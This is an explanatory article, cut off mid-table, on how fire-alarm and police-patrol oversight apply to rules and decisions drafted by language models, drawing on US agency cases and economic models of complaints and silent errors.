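# Fire-alarm and police-patrol oversight of AI-drafted rules, memos and decisions

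## What are fire-alarm and police-patrol oversight?

Fire-alarm oversight and police-patrol oversight are two ways of supervising officials who act on someone else's behalf. Under police-patrol oversight, the overseer inspects a sample of decisions whether or not anyone has complained. For example, a benefits office might recheck every hundredth file. Under fire-alarm oversight, the overseer sets up rights and procedures that let affected parties detect and report bad decisions, and acts when they do. A tribunal that hears appeals from refused applicants is one example.

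The names come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), an article in the *American Journal of Political Science* about how the US Congress supervises the executive branch. The distinction has become pressing again because agencies and courts now work with AI-drafted decisions, and somebody has to find the mistakes that some of them contain. These decisions include rules, memos, reports and individual rulings that a language model largely wrote and a human official approved.

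### The argument of 1984

Legislatures leave many decisions to agencies. The Affordable Care Act, the US health-insurance law, is more than 2,400 pages long, but Congress left open whether insured women must pay for contraception. The Department of Health and Human Services decided that by rule, as Magazinnik explains in the MIT lecture course *Introduction to the American Political Process*.

Political scientists describe oversight as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Because the principal cannot watch everything, the agent knows more about the work and can use that advantage to slack or pursue other aims. McCubbins and Schwartz treated Congress as the principal and the agencies as its agents, and they gave a large role to third parties, namely the citizens, firms and interest groups affected by the agencies' decisions. A third party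 who can report an error is an alarm-raiser. The institution that receives the alarm and can correct the decision is the responder. In the 1984 article the responder is usually Congress, but a court, a tribunal, an agency head or an ombudsman can also fill that role.

When McCubbins and Schwartz published their article, scholars often complained that Congress neglected oversight. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) trace the complaint to work by Bibby, Lowi and Ogul between 1968 and 1976. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that such critics had looked for police-patrol oversight and overlooked fire-alarm oversight.

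Magazinnik identifies three assumptions behind their reply. The technological assumption is that Congress can choose between two methods, patrols and alarms. Patrols are centralized, active, direct and expensive. Staff read documents, commission scientific studies, observe work in the field and hold hearings. For alarms, Congress gives outsiders access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help in acting together. The motivational assumption is that members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they seek credit and avoid blame. The institutional assumption is that executive agencies act as agents of Congress.

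A legislator should therefore prefer alarms to patrols. On patrol, a member spends staff time on files, most of which contain nothing any voter objects to. With an alarm system, interest groups pay for the monitoring, and the complaints that reach the member's office concern things constituents already care about. A member who gets a bad decision reversed can also claim credit for it. McCubbins and Schwartz also concluded that legislators will not neglect this type of oversight, since it requires almost nothing of them and brings them rewards, and that the bureaucracy is therefore more accountable than its critics believed.

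Later research supports part of this. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. MacDonald and McGrath note that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring and often answer alarms to look good to interest groups and constituents, which fits the motivational assumption well. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that researchers knew far less about when individual legislators intervene in an agency's decision than about the procedures that are supposed to make intervention unnecessary. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, returned to the separate problem of how much an overseer can learn from a complaint.

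The objection that matters most for AI drafting concerns the institutional assumption. Rachel Potter, who wrote *Bending the Rules*, thinks it is too rigid to place Congress above and agencies below. Agencies move first, and they can choose procedures that favor the outcome they want. If she is right, the agency being supervised has some control over how easily anyone can sound the alarm.

### Cheap text and careful reading

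McCubbins and Schwartz were concerned with who bears the burden of monitoring. They had no reason to ask what would happen if the amount of material to monitor rose sharply while the number of people able to check it did not. Until recently, the labor of writing kept the amount of material roughly in proportion to the number of people who could check it, since a complex federal regulation takes months or years to write and revise.

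The US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to change that. In December 2025, more than 100 of its employees attended a demonstration of Gemini, Google's language model, drafting regulations. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported the plan in January 2026, drawing on department records and interviews with six staff members. One attendee recalled the presenter estimating that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The presenter typed in a topic, and Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens notice and comment. In that US procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must answer the significant ones. The draft appeared to lack the actual text of the regulation. Models have improved considerably since then, so this omission is weak evidence about what DOT would get today.

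The department's targets are better evidence of what it wanted. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. On quality, he said, "We want good enough." Three people present said the presenter showed little concern about hallucinations, which are baseless claims stated as fact in a language model's output, such as a reference to a court case that does not exist. The presenter expected staff to catch these errors, which one employee took to mean that the job would become proofreading. Since January 2025, the department had lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

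The scale of the plan is uncertain. Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no government-wide effort to write rules with AI, and one attributed DOT's claim to lead the field to marketing. But a staff member briefed on the work said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time.

The Department of Transportation (2026) has since issued an order on its own use of AI. Its header is dated August 26, 2026, but the effective date lacks a day. The order requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results that go into a final action document, and the department's chief data and AI officer to audit the policy every year. The employee's review is neither a patrol nor an alarm, because it is done inside the drafting body by the people whose work an overseer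 would want to examine. DOT keeps prompts and outputs for seven days, then automatically destroys them unless staff have moved them into an official recordkeeping system. Comment periods on proposed rules usually run for 30 to 60 days, so these records can be destroyed before outsiders have finished commenting.

A second project went further in design, though perhaps not in use. SweetREX is a deregulation tool from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk once headed. DOGE pitched it in the summer of 2025 to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). DOGE's own guides and slides, released as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), set out the process:

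1. A language model compares each section of a department's regulations with the statutes behind it and recommends keeping the section, deleting it or deleting part of it.
2. Program staff go through the recommendations in a spreadsheet, one row to a section, and agree or disagree.
3. The software turns the spreadsheet into draft rulemaking documents, which attorneys edit.
4. After the comment period the software groups the public's comments by argument, staff select the arguments that belong in the final rule, and the software drafts it.

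According to the slides, drafting the rulemaking documents would take 10 hours per section without AI and half an hour with it, and analyzing hundreds of thousands of comments would take a few minutes. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop, in *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, that DOGE's estimates of the existing workload were badly wrong, and that reviewing comments often took weeks even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly.

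DOGE assured staff that they would control every decision, but the form they had to fill in favored deletion, which was "the default case". A reviewer who wanted to keep a section against the model's advice had to write three or four sentences on why it was essential, while about one sentence was enough to delete a section that the model would have kept. Reviewers also recommended the procedure for each change. For deletions they expected to be uncontroversial, they could choose a direct final rule, which takes effect without a prior round of comment unless significant objections arrive. So the people who accepted a deletion also had a say in how much chance outsiders would get to contest it, which is very close to what Potter describes.

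Nobody outside the government seems to know whether HUD ever used the tool. A person familiar with the records told FedScoop that they do not show whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule with it, and that a search of the *Federal Register*, where agencies publish their rules, would not show it either. HUD's public inventory of AI uses does not list SweetREX, and its press office did not answer FedScoop's questions. The guides became public only because Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, requested records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Treasury Department has reported a similar tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

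More text strains both types of oversight. A patrol with a fixed staff can review only a smaller share of it. Alarms still demand little of the legislature, but the groups that do the watching have more to read and no larger budget. Language models can do some of that reading. Tara Aida, quoted in *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's (2026) memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, says that reading, summarizing and drafting all now take little effort, and worries that US rulemaking law still treats the written word as a proxy for thought. Models can help find errors that a reader can check against other text. For example, a model can look up a citation faster than a lawyer can. Models help much less when the check depends on facts outside the document, such as how a valve fails or what a claimant earned in March, because someone has to have those facts and be willing to bring them forward.

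### Who sees the document, and who may contest it

Whether an alarm is possible at all depends first on the type of document.

| Document | Who sees it | Who may contest it |
|---|---|---|
| General rule, such as a pipeline safety standard | Everyone, once the agency publishes the proposal or the final text | Anyone may comment on a proposal; people and firms that the rule harms may sue |
| Individual decision, such as the refusal of a benefit | The agency and the person it concerns | That person, by appeal; rarely anyone else |
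| Court document, such as a lawyer's brief or a judge's order | The court and the parties, and usually the public | The opposing party in the same case; the losing party on appeal |
| Internal memo or report | Officials, and outsiders if the body publishes, discloses or leaks it | Nobody, as a rule, has a formal right to; journalists, researchers and legislators can press for a correction |

The opposing lawyer is almost ideally placed to raise the alarm about a mistake in a legal brief, because that lawyer is paid to read it, knows the law and gains from every mistake. A general rule has many more potential readers, but few of them have enough at stake to work through a long preamble. With individual decisions, detection depends on one person, who has no reason to object to a mistake in their own favor. A wrongly granted benefit is the standard example of a silent error, one that no affected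 party has both the knowledge and the motive to report.

A visible decision can also rest on internal documents. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters per grant, whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities fell under the diversity programs that officials wanted to eliminate. The grantees could see that their money had stopped, but the use of ChatGPT came to light through a lawsuit over the cancellations, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

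### The detection chain

The detection chain is the six steps between an error and its repair. In an invented example, a proposed rule would let gas companies inspect their pipelines less often, and its AI-drafted preamble cites a safety study for a finding that the study does not contain.

1. **Seen.** Someone outside the agency reads the passage and notices that something is wrong. An engineer at a pipeline company might. A family living beside the pipeline almost certainly will not.
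2. **Proved.** The alarm-raiser needs evidence. Here the study itself is enough. To show that a model invented the finding and no official checked it, the alarm-raiser would need the prompts and drafts, which the agency may have destroyed.
3. **Reported.** Reporting takes time and sometimes a lawyer, and the person who knows must also want to speak. The engineer's employer saves money under the new rule.
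4. **Heard.** The responder has to take in the complaint and give it weight. DOT now uses AI to categorize comments and detect their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from a Bloomberg report. A comment that the software files simply as "opposed" may lose the one fact that made it useful. In court the complaint meets the presumption of regularity, the judges' starting assumption that officials did their duty properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise.
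5. **Corrected.** The responder changes the decision, or makes the agency do so. A US court can set a rule aside under arbitrary-and-capricious review, which asks whether the agency reasonably explained what it did.
6. **Cause removed.** The agency finds out why the error arose and changes the prompt, the template or the way staff check drafts.

AI drafting makes the sixth step more important. Two tired officials will usually make different mistakes, but a model working from one set of instructions can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of documents (a shared-cause error). DOGE described SweetREX as running on more than 8,000 words of prompts, with nine criteria for judging regulations. If one of those criteria were based on a misreading of the law, the error could affect every section the tool examined, and a successful complaint about one section would not correct the others.

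Each step acts only on the errors that got through the step before, so the share of errors that ends in a correction is the product of five separate rates. If 80% of errors passed each step, about 33% would be corrected (0.8 to the fifth power), and about 26% would also lead someone to remove the cause. These rates are made up, and real ones surely vary more from step to step. A single weak step limits the share of errors corrected, so if outsiders notice one error in twenty, complaints cannot correct more than 5% of errors, no matter how generous the right of appeal is.

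In a police patrol, an inspector reads a sample of documents, proves any errors and reports them, without waiting for a complaint and often with access to files that outsiders never see. If the sample is random, the inspector can also estimate the errors in the documents that nobody inspected. Someone still has to accept the findings and act on them.

Complaint counts, by contrast, include only the errors that passed the first three steps. An agency that receives no complaints may have issued sound decisions, or decisions with faults that nobody outside the agency could see, prove or afford to report.

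## When can an overseer learn from a complaint?

A complaint shows that somebody is unhappy with a decision, but not that the decision was wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz's 1984 case for fire alarms depended on legislators being able to tell the difference. Ten years later, in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) wrote that scholars on both sides of the debate about delegation had assumed an answer to whether legislators could do this, without working one out. Pessimists assumed that legislators could never overcome the expertise of officials, while optimists, among whom they listed McCubbins and Schwartz, assumed that legislators who had the means to overcome it would do so.

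A legislature that does not want to pay for inspection has to ask the agency or listen to an informed outsider. The agency may prefer to keep what it knows private, and the outsider has its own interests and may mislead the legislature.

### A model of the alarm

The model in the 1994 article has two players, a legislature and an alarm-raiser. An agency has proposed a new policy, and the legislature must accept it or keep the status quo. Policies are points on a line from 0 to 1. Each player has a favorite point and is worse off the further the final policy lies from it. The legislature's payoff is −|x − P|, where P is its favorite point and x is the final policy.

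The legislature knows where the status quo lies but may not know where the proposal lies. The alarm-raiser does know. The legislature may also be unsure what the alarm-raiser wants. Play then goes as follows:

1. The alarm-raiser tells the legislature either that the proposal is better for it than the status quo or that it is worse. Both statements may be lies.
2. With probability *v*, a verifier reveals where the proposal really lies. An alarm-raiser whom the verifier exposes as a liar pays a penalty *t*, so the expected penalty for lying is *t* × *v*.
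3. The legislature may pay to inspect the proposal itself. This is the police patrol, and in the model it always succeeds.
4. The legislature accepts or rejects the proposal.

Lupia and McCubbins define learning as a change in the legislature's beliefs according to Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They find four conditions under which the legislature can learn from an alarm.

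An overseer can learn from a complaint when there is a penalty for lying, because the penalty deters lies that would gain the speaker little. If a legislature is told that a proposal is better than the status quo, it can then rule out that the proposal is slightly worse. It can't rule out that the proposal is disastrous, because a big enough gain would make the lie worth the risk. Similar preferences also help, since someone who wants what the legislature wants has no reason to mislead it. So does a chance of verification, because the legislature may learn the truth directly and because lying becomes riskier.

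The remaining condition is costly action. If the agency had to spend time and money to make its proposal, the legislature can infer that the proposal would change policy by enough to justify the effort. Notice and comment requires US agencies to spend both, and AI drafting removes some of that burden. If a tool like SweetREX saves as much drafting time as DOGE promised, the legislature can infer less about how large a change an agency wants from the fact that it made a proposal.

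Except in extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient for the legislature to learn from an alarm. If all four are missing, it learns nothing, and delegating the task amounts to giving up control unless the legislature has the resources to inspect the work.

The article's numerical example shows how little a plausible alarm can help a legislature. The legislature's favorite point is 0.5, the status quo is 0.2 and the agency's favorite point is 0.1. The legislature thinks the proposal is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line. Keeping the status quo would give it a payoff of −0.3, while accepting an unknown proposal gives it −0.25 on average, so it accepts. The agency has proposed 0.1, so the legislature gets −0.4. Lupia and McCubbins then add one feature at a time.

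| Arrangement | Payoff the legislature expects from accepting | Its decision | Payoff it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm, and proposing is free | −0.25 | Accepts | −0.4 |
| The agency pays 0.05 to propose | About −0.24 | Accepts | −0.4 |
| An alarm-raiser is added, who can lie without penalty | −0.167, after hearing "better" | Accepts | −0.4 |
| Lying now carries an expected penalty of 0.1 | Below −0.3, after hearing "worse" | Rejects | −0.3 |

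In the third row, the alarm-raiser secretly shares the agency's favorite point, but the legislature believes there is an 80% chance that the alarm-raiser shares its own. It puts the chance that they agree about this proposal slightly higher, at 84.4%, because either type of alarm-raiser would dislike a proposal above 0.8. So the legislature believes the alarm-raiser's lie and becomes more confident in a bad decision. In the last row, lying would gain the alarm-raiser 0.1, the distance between the status quo and the proposal, but the expected penalty cancels that gain, so the alarm-raiser tells the truth.

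An 80% chance that the alarm-raiser shares the overseer's preferences is a generous assumption. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a published comment on the model, pointed out that the people who report on a regulation are usually those who gain or lose from it. Legislators and agencies answer to both groups and end up somewhere between them, so alarm-raisers are nearly always more extreme than the overseer, and the overseer knows it. For example, Congress knows fairly well what the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and the National Coal Association think of air-quality standards. Bawn's point is even stronger for individual decisions, where everyone knows that a refused applicant wants the benefit. The complainant's preferences then give the overseer no reason to believe the complaint, so the overseer has to rely on penalties, costs or verification.

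Penalties for lying need not be large or certain. In Lupia and McCubbins's account, it is enough that some liars are caught, that some of those are punished, and that the punishment hurts. They expected catching liars to be the hard part, and suggested setting rival alarm-raisers against each other so that each has a reason to expose the other's falsehoods. That works for issues that many informed groups care about, such as a contested pollution rule, but a dispute over one person's housing benefit has no rival group to check the claimant's story. Language models add a further difficulty, because a penalty for lying deters only people who know they are lying, and a claimant whose AI-written appeal contains a hallucination may sincerely believe it.

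### Silent errors and officials who give in

Missing complaints are a problem for overseers, as well as false alarms. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an official who decides whether to grant a benefit, using information that is right with probability *q*. The applicant knows whether the benefit is due but wants it either way. Applicants therefore complain when they are wrongly refused, but keep quiet when they wrongly receive the benefit, which makes the second mistake a silent error. Similarly, guilty suspects do not report a police officer who fails to arrest them.

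Silent errors make the overseer's work harder, because without a complaint a wrong grant looks just like a right one. They also change what officials do. Suppose an official thinks an application should fail. Refusing it is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, in which case the applicant complains and the overseer investigates with some probability *r*(refusal). Granting it is a mistake with probability *q*, but then nobody complains, and the overseer discovers the mistake only by inspecting grants, which it does with probability *r*(grant). If the official suffers the same penalty for either kind of mistake, an honest refusal is worthwhile only when

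(1 − *q*) × *r*(refusal) ≤ *q* × *r*(grant).

If an official is right 90% of the time and the overseer investigates every complaint, the left side is 0.1. The overseer must then also inspect at least 11% of the grants, which nobody has complained about. If it inspects fewer, the official is safer granting applications that should be denied.

An overseer that thinks only about catching errors will usually inspect too few grants. In Prendergast's main worked case, where the cost of investigating rises with the square of its frequency, such an overseer would inspect 10% of this official's grants, slightly less than is needed to keep the official honest. Under the best policy, the overseer then inspects more grants than their error rate seems to justify, and deliberately leaves some valid complaints uninvestigated so that officials are less afraid of refusing people.

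The size of the distortion depends on how competent the official is. If the official is right 90% of the time, Prendergast's formula has the overseer investigate 99% of complaints and 11% of grants, which is hardly a distortion. If the official is right 70% of the time, the figures are 89% and 38%. The overseer therefore ignores more of the valid complaints when the official is less competent. This matters for AI drafting if staff approve drafts without knowing the files well. They cannot be confident that a refusal is right, so the threat of complaints would push them strongly toward granting. An agency that adjusted its prompts to reduce complaints could produce the same shift toward granting without any official intending it.

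Ignoring valid complaints may be the best policy for the overseer, but it is not the best for the people who made them, and a tribunal with a legal duty to hear every appeal cannot adopt it. A system with such a tribunal can still inspect more grants, so that half of the result is more useful in practice. The model also applies only where the client and the overseer want different things. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, found that feedback improves decisions when the two have similar preferences and can do harm when their preferences diverge. A claimant and a benefits agency may well disagree about whether money is due, but both want it to reach the right bank account, so a complaint about a wrong account number does not distort the agency's decisions.

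The Los Angeles police offer some evidence that officials do give in. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* summarizes Prendergast's follow-up study of what happened after the department tightened its oversight in 1998, partly in response to news reports of misconduct in an anti-gang squad. The department had been investigating between 50% and 70% of complaints, but it began investigating all of them and made complaining easier. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999. The department fired 55 officers for wrongdoing in 1998, up from an average of 13 a year between 1992 and 1997. Narcotics arrests then fell by half between 1998 and 2001. Prendergast describes the officers' new habit of driving through poor neighborhoods without getting out of the car as "drive and wave."

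The theory predicts the fall in narcotics arrests, since nobody complains about a drug arrest that an officer did not make. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison of one police force following a scandal. Officers may also have stopped making some arrests that they should never have made, and that reduction would count as a success for the complaint system.

### Crying wolf

An alarm-raiser who never lies can still lose the overseer's attention by reporting genuine but trivial breaches. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2014) models a higher court that supervises a lower one with different views. A third party, such as a dissenting judge, a litigant or an interest group, can go to the trouble of signaling that the lower court has defied the higher court's wishes. The higher court must then decide whether the case is worth its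 time. If it takes the case, it always learns the facts, so a false alarm would achieve nothing and nobody in the model sounds one.

Some invented numbers show the mechanism. Cases lie on a line, and the higher court wants a conservative ruling in every case below 0.8. The lower court rules liberally from 0.4 upward, so a case at 0.4 is a serious breach and a case at 0.79 is barely one. If the alarm-raiser reports only the cases between 0.4 and 0.5, the average reported case lies at 0.45, and correcting it is worth 0.35 to the higher court. If the effort a review takes is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the court reviews 35% of the reported cases. If the alarm-raiser instead reports every breach up to 0.8, correcting the average reported case is worth only 0.2, and the court reviews 20%. The court cannot tell from the alarm which breaches are serious, so it reviews a smaller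 share of those too.

These numbers apply only if the lower court's behavior stays fixed. In the full model the lower court responds to the alarms, and once they are too frequent to deter it, it defies the higher court more often than it would if the alarm-raiser were more selective. Alarm-raisers who have extreme views or lose little by complaining are the most likely to complain this often. Even one who shares the higher court's preferences exactly will complain too much, because the decision to complain comes after the lower court has ruled, too late to influence its ruling. Beim and colleagues quote Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's warning about the "danger of crying wolf too often".

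Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2015) later tested part of the theory on US appeals courts in *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy*. A panel of three judges decides each case, and the full court can vote to rehear it, which happens in about 1% of cases. They compared the panel decisions that full courts reheard between 1986 and 2002 with a random sample of decisions that were not reheard. After a dissent by the judge whose role on the panel fitted that of a whistleblower, the chance of a rehearing was 3% if that judge was ideologically far from the majority and 17% if the judge was close to it, and so had less reason to object.

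Other differences between the cases could explain some of the gap, but it is large and in the predicted direction. Whether the same pattern holds for complaints about agencies depends on who is complaining. Judges on the full court know their colleagues and can discount a habitual dissenter, but a benefits tribunal hears from most claimants only once and has no record by which to judge them. The analogy is closer for law firms and advocacy groups that complain repeatedly. If such a group uses a language model to list every defect in every decision it sees, the responder may stop reading even if every item on the list is true.

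### Evidence that is cheap to check

An overseer that can check a complaint has less need to judge the complainant. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, argue that most alarms depend on the complaint being checkable. In their model, voters must decide whether to keep a politician in office, and they hear about the politician's record from a third party. The third party may be neutral, a rival candidate, or an interest group that wants one policy whatever the circumstances. They compare "cheap talk", which voters can only take on trust, with hard evidence, which voters can check with almost no effort.

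With cheap talk, voters learn only from the neutral party. The rival would call the politician incompetent whatever the facts, and the interest group would always praise its favorite policy, so voters learn nothing from either. With hard evidence, voters learn something from all three, even though the biased parties hold back whatever does not suit them. If the politician can also publish hard evidence of success, the politician and the rival together reveal everything either of them knows, much as opposing lawyers do in court.

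By this standard, a complaint that a cited report lacks a certain sentence is hard evidence, while a complaint that an inspector misjudged a roof's condition is closer to cheap talk until someone visits the house.

Hard evidence can also distort decisions, because evidence of a mistake may be easier to find after one choice than after the other. In the same model, a politician of limited skill then has a reason to make the choice whose mistakes are harder to expose, even when it looks wrong. When a rival holds the evidence, this happens if the ratio of the higher chance of exposure to the lower is greater than *q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the politician's judgment is right. For someone who is right 60% of the time, the threshold is 1.5. An official may be similarly tempted to grant an application if the applicant can contest a refusal with documents but nobody will examine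 a grant. The model therefore offers a different explanation for the giving-in that Prendergast described.

### When complaining becomes cheap

Language models can write an appeal or an objection in a minute, which makes complaining easier for everybody. In an invented example, an agency issues 10,000 decisions, of which 5% are wrong. Every wrong decision harms the person who receives it, so every error gives someone a reason to complain. At first, 40% of the people with a wrong decision complain, along with 2% of the people with a right one. When complaining becomes easier, the rates rise to 60% and 20%.

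| | Complaining takes effort | Complaining is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about wrong decisions | 200 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Complaints about right decisions | 190 of 9,500 | 1,900 of 9,500 |
| All complaints | 390 (3.9% of decisions) | 2,200 (22% of decisions) |
| Share of complaints that are justified | 51% | 14% |

Bayes's rule explains the drop. Before anyone complains, the odds that a decision is wrong are 1 to 19. A complaint multiplies those odds by the ratio of the complaint rate for wrong decisions to the rate for right ones. At first the ratio is 40 to 2, or 20, which makes the odds 20 to 19. Afterwards it is 60 to 20, or 3, which makes the odds only 3 to 19. People who received right decisions outnumber those who received wrong ones by 19 to 1, and most of them had stayed silent before, so making it easier for everyone to complain adds far more complaints from them than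 from people who received wrong decisions.

More people with a good case have come forward, yet the agency may correct fewer errors. If its staff can investigate only 390 complaints and choose them at random, they will find about 53 errors, down from 200. To find 200 again, they would have to investigate nearly 1,500. A patrol that inspected 390 decisions at random would find about 20 errors. Complaints are therefore still the better way to find errors that hurt people, but they now turn up less than three times as many as a patrol, down from about ten times.

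The crucial assumption is the jump from 2% to 20% among people with correct decisions. Prendergast notes that if complaining is very little trouble compared with the possible benefit, every refused applicant may complain, and the overseer then learns nothing from the complaints. But in the 2003 model complaining is almost no trouble and complaints stay informative, because investigations never err and a person who was rightly refused has nothing to gain. Real investigators make mistakes, and many applicants do not know whether they qualify. People who were rightly refused are therefore most likely to complain in large numbers where the rules are obscure and appeals sometimes succeed by luck.

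Language models could also make complaints more informative. A model that explains the rules accurately might persuade some people that the refusal was correct, so that they never complain. It could help others attach the payslip or medical letter that proves their case, which turns an unsupported claim into something closer to hard evidence. The agency could also use a model to sort the complaints. Suppose, again with invented figures, that software compares each of the 2,200 complaints with the agency's records and passes on 80% of the justified ones and 10% of the rest. Staff would receive 430 complaints, of which 240, or 56%, would be justified, and they would correct more errors than they did when complaining took effort.

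Cameron and Gordon's result supports this reply in theory, but only for claims that are easy to check. To bring the share of justified complaints back to 51%, the software must be almost seven times as likely to pass on a justified complaint as an unjustified one. That seems feasible when the dispute is about a date, a sum or a quotation. It is much harder when the only evidence is the applicant's own account, and good writing no longer helps identify justified complaints, because a model can make a hopeless appeal as fluent as a strong one. In the example, the software also discards 60 justified complaints along with 1,710 unjustified ones, and the agency will not know about the 60 unless someone inspects a sample of the discarded complaints.

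## Which errors in AI drafts can the people affected see?

Someone affected by a decision will find an error in it only if they see the text that contains the error, have information that contradicts it, and have a reason to compare the two. Few readers of a published rule have such information, but the person who receives an individual decision often knows the facts of the case better than the agency does.

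The people affected may not even see the text. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that people subject to automated decisions often get no notice of them and no real chance to inspect them.

### A refusal letter with seven errors

In an invented example, Ana, a cleaner with one child, applies for help with her rent. She earned $1,240 in March from two jobs and paid $300 for childcare. The program accepts people with incomes of up to $1,100 a month after childcare costs, and Ana's is $940, so she qualifies. A language model drafts a refusal letter anyway, and an official approves it.

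| Type of error | In Ana's letter | What it takes to notice | Who is likely to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact about the person | Her March earnings appear as $1,980, because the model counted a $740 payslip twice | Her payslips | Ana |
| Misread law | The model compared her earnings with the limit before deducting childcare costs | The regulation, and some practice in reading it | A lawyer |
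| Invented source | The letter cites a paragraph of official guidance on childcare costs that does not exist | The guidance | A lawyer, or Ana if she looks it up |
| Omitted evidence | The letter leaves out a caseworker's note that one of her jobs was about to end | The agency's file | A lawyer who obtains the file |
| Plausible reason that was not the real one | The letter gives her income as the reason, but the official had decided to refuse her because of a fraud score and asked the model to write a refusal | The prompt and the score | Nobody outside the agency |
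| Error in the person's favor | An old debt to the agency appears as $60 instead of $600 | Her own records | Nobody outside the agency |
| Small bias across many cases | The model treats irregular earnings slightly more harshly than a regular wage | Thousands of other decisions | Nobody outside the agency |

Ana will probably notice the wrong earnings as soon as she reads the letter. But if the agency corrects only that figure, she still loses, because $1,240 is above the limit. She wins only if someone also notices the missing childcare deduction. The payslip error may help her by giving her a reason to show the letter to a lawyer, who then reads the rest of it. If the model had added up her payslips correctly, Ana might have accepted the refusal.

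Whether a person can see that evidence was omitted depends on who supplied it. If Ana had sent the agency a letter from her employer, she would know that the refusal ignored it. She does not know about the caseworker's note, so she cannot tell that it was left out. She may well notice the silent error about the debt, but she has no reason to report it.

Some errors of law are also harder to check than others. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* points out that a lawyer can easily decide whether a rule agrees with one particular case, but would struggle to confirm that it agrees with all relevant precedent. Anyone can look up the paragraph that Ana's letter cites, but finding a paragraph that would have helped her and that the letter omits requires knowing the guidance as a whole.

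Nobody could detect the small bias from Ana's letter alone, however carefully they read it. Suppose the agency refuses 20% of applicants with one job and 23% of otherwise identical applicants with several. A researcher would need about 2,900 decisions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The agency has all of its decisions, but each refused applicant has only their own.

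### The stated reason and the real one

A false reason is especially hard to expose because every statement in the text may be true. *Some First Principles* warns that language models will probably follow a user's direction to produce weak but defensible arguments. It recommends that the officials who review a draft also see the prompts used to produce it. Claimants and commenters normally see neither the prompts nor earlier drafts.

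An early experiment on rulemaking illustrates the difficulty. In *AI-Generated Regulation*, Raso (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a Department of Transportation proposal on refunds for delayed baggage, along with the substantive public comments, and asked for a final rule. Raso then compared the result with the rule the department issued. The department had received about 29 comments, including 14 from airlines and four from consumer groups. Raso repeated the exercise with only four comments, two from airline associations and two from the consumer side.

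| Version | Refund due after a domestic flight | Refund due after an international flight | When the delay starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department's proposal | 12 hours | 25 hours | When the passenger can leave the plane |
| Department's final rule | 12 hours | 15 or 30 hours, depending on the length of the flight | When the passenger can leave the plane |
| Claude, all substantive comments | 18 hours | 30 hours | When the passenger reports the missing bag |
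| Claude, four comments | 12 hours | 15 hours | When the passenger can leave the plane |

Every important change Claude recommended after reading the full set of comments favored the airlines, but its draft based on the balanced set came much closer to the department's rule. Raso concluded that the number of comments on each side may have swayed the model, although agencies are supposed to weigh how persuasive comments are. The draft justified the longer deadlines by citing the operational difficulties of airlines, particularly low-cost carriers. A consumer group could have disputed that justification, but it could not have learned from the draft that the number of airline comments might have mattered more. Raso could test this only by running the model again on different comments.

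The test is weak evidence about the cause. Raso reports one draft for each set of comments, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Cutting the set to four comments removed some arguments as well as the repetition. The model is also long out of date, so the result does not measure what agencies would get now.

The 2025 draft also had flaws that outsiders could see: it read more like a summary than a rule, gave very brief reasons and ignored some of the issues that commenters had raised. A group that has submitted a comment can easily tell when the agency has not answered it. A model that wrote fuller explanations would remove that warning sign, even if it was still counting comments.

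The official who approves a draft has the file and the prompt, and so could in principle catch errors that outsiders cannot. Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and found that most research suggested people could not reliably perform the oversight tasks in those policies. That research predates today's language models and mainly concerned predictive systems, such as those that score defendants' risk. It is still a reason not to treat an official's approval as proof that somebody checked the text.

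### What readers notice in fluent text

Real readers miss many errors that their own information contradicts, even when that information is in front of them, whereas the example of Ana's letter assumes a reader who notices them all.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 paid online workers each saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's explanation of whether the behavior in it was acceptable. Some explanations were intact, and the others each contained one error that the researchers had inserted. The researchers asked every worker whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

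| What the explanation contained | Readers who reported an error | Compared with intact explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted error | 15.5% | |
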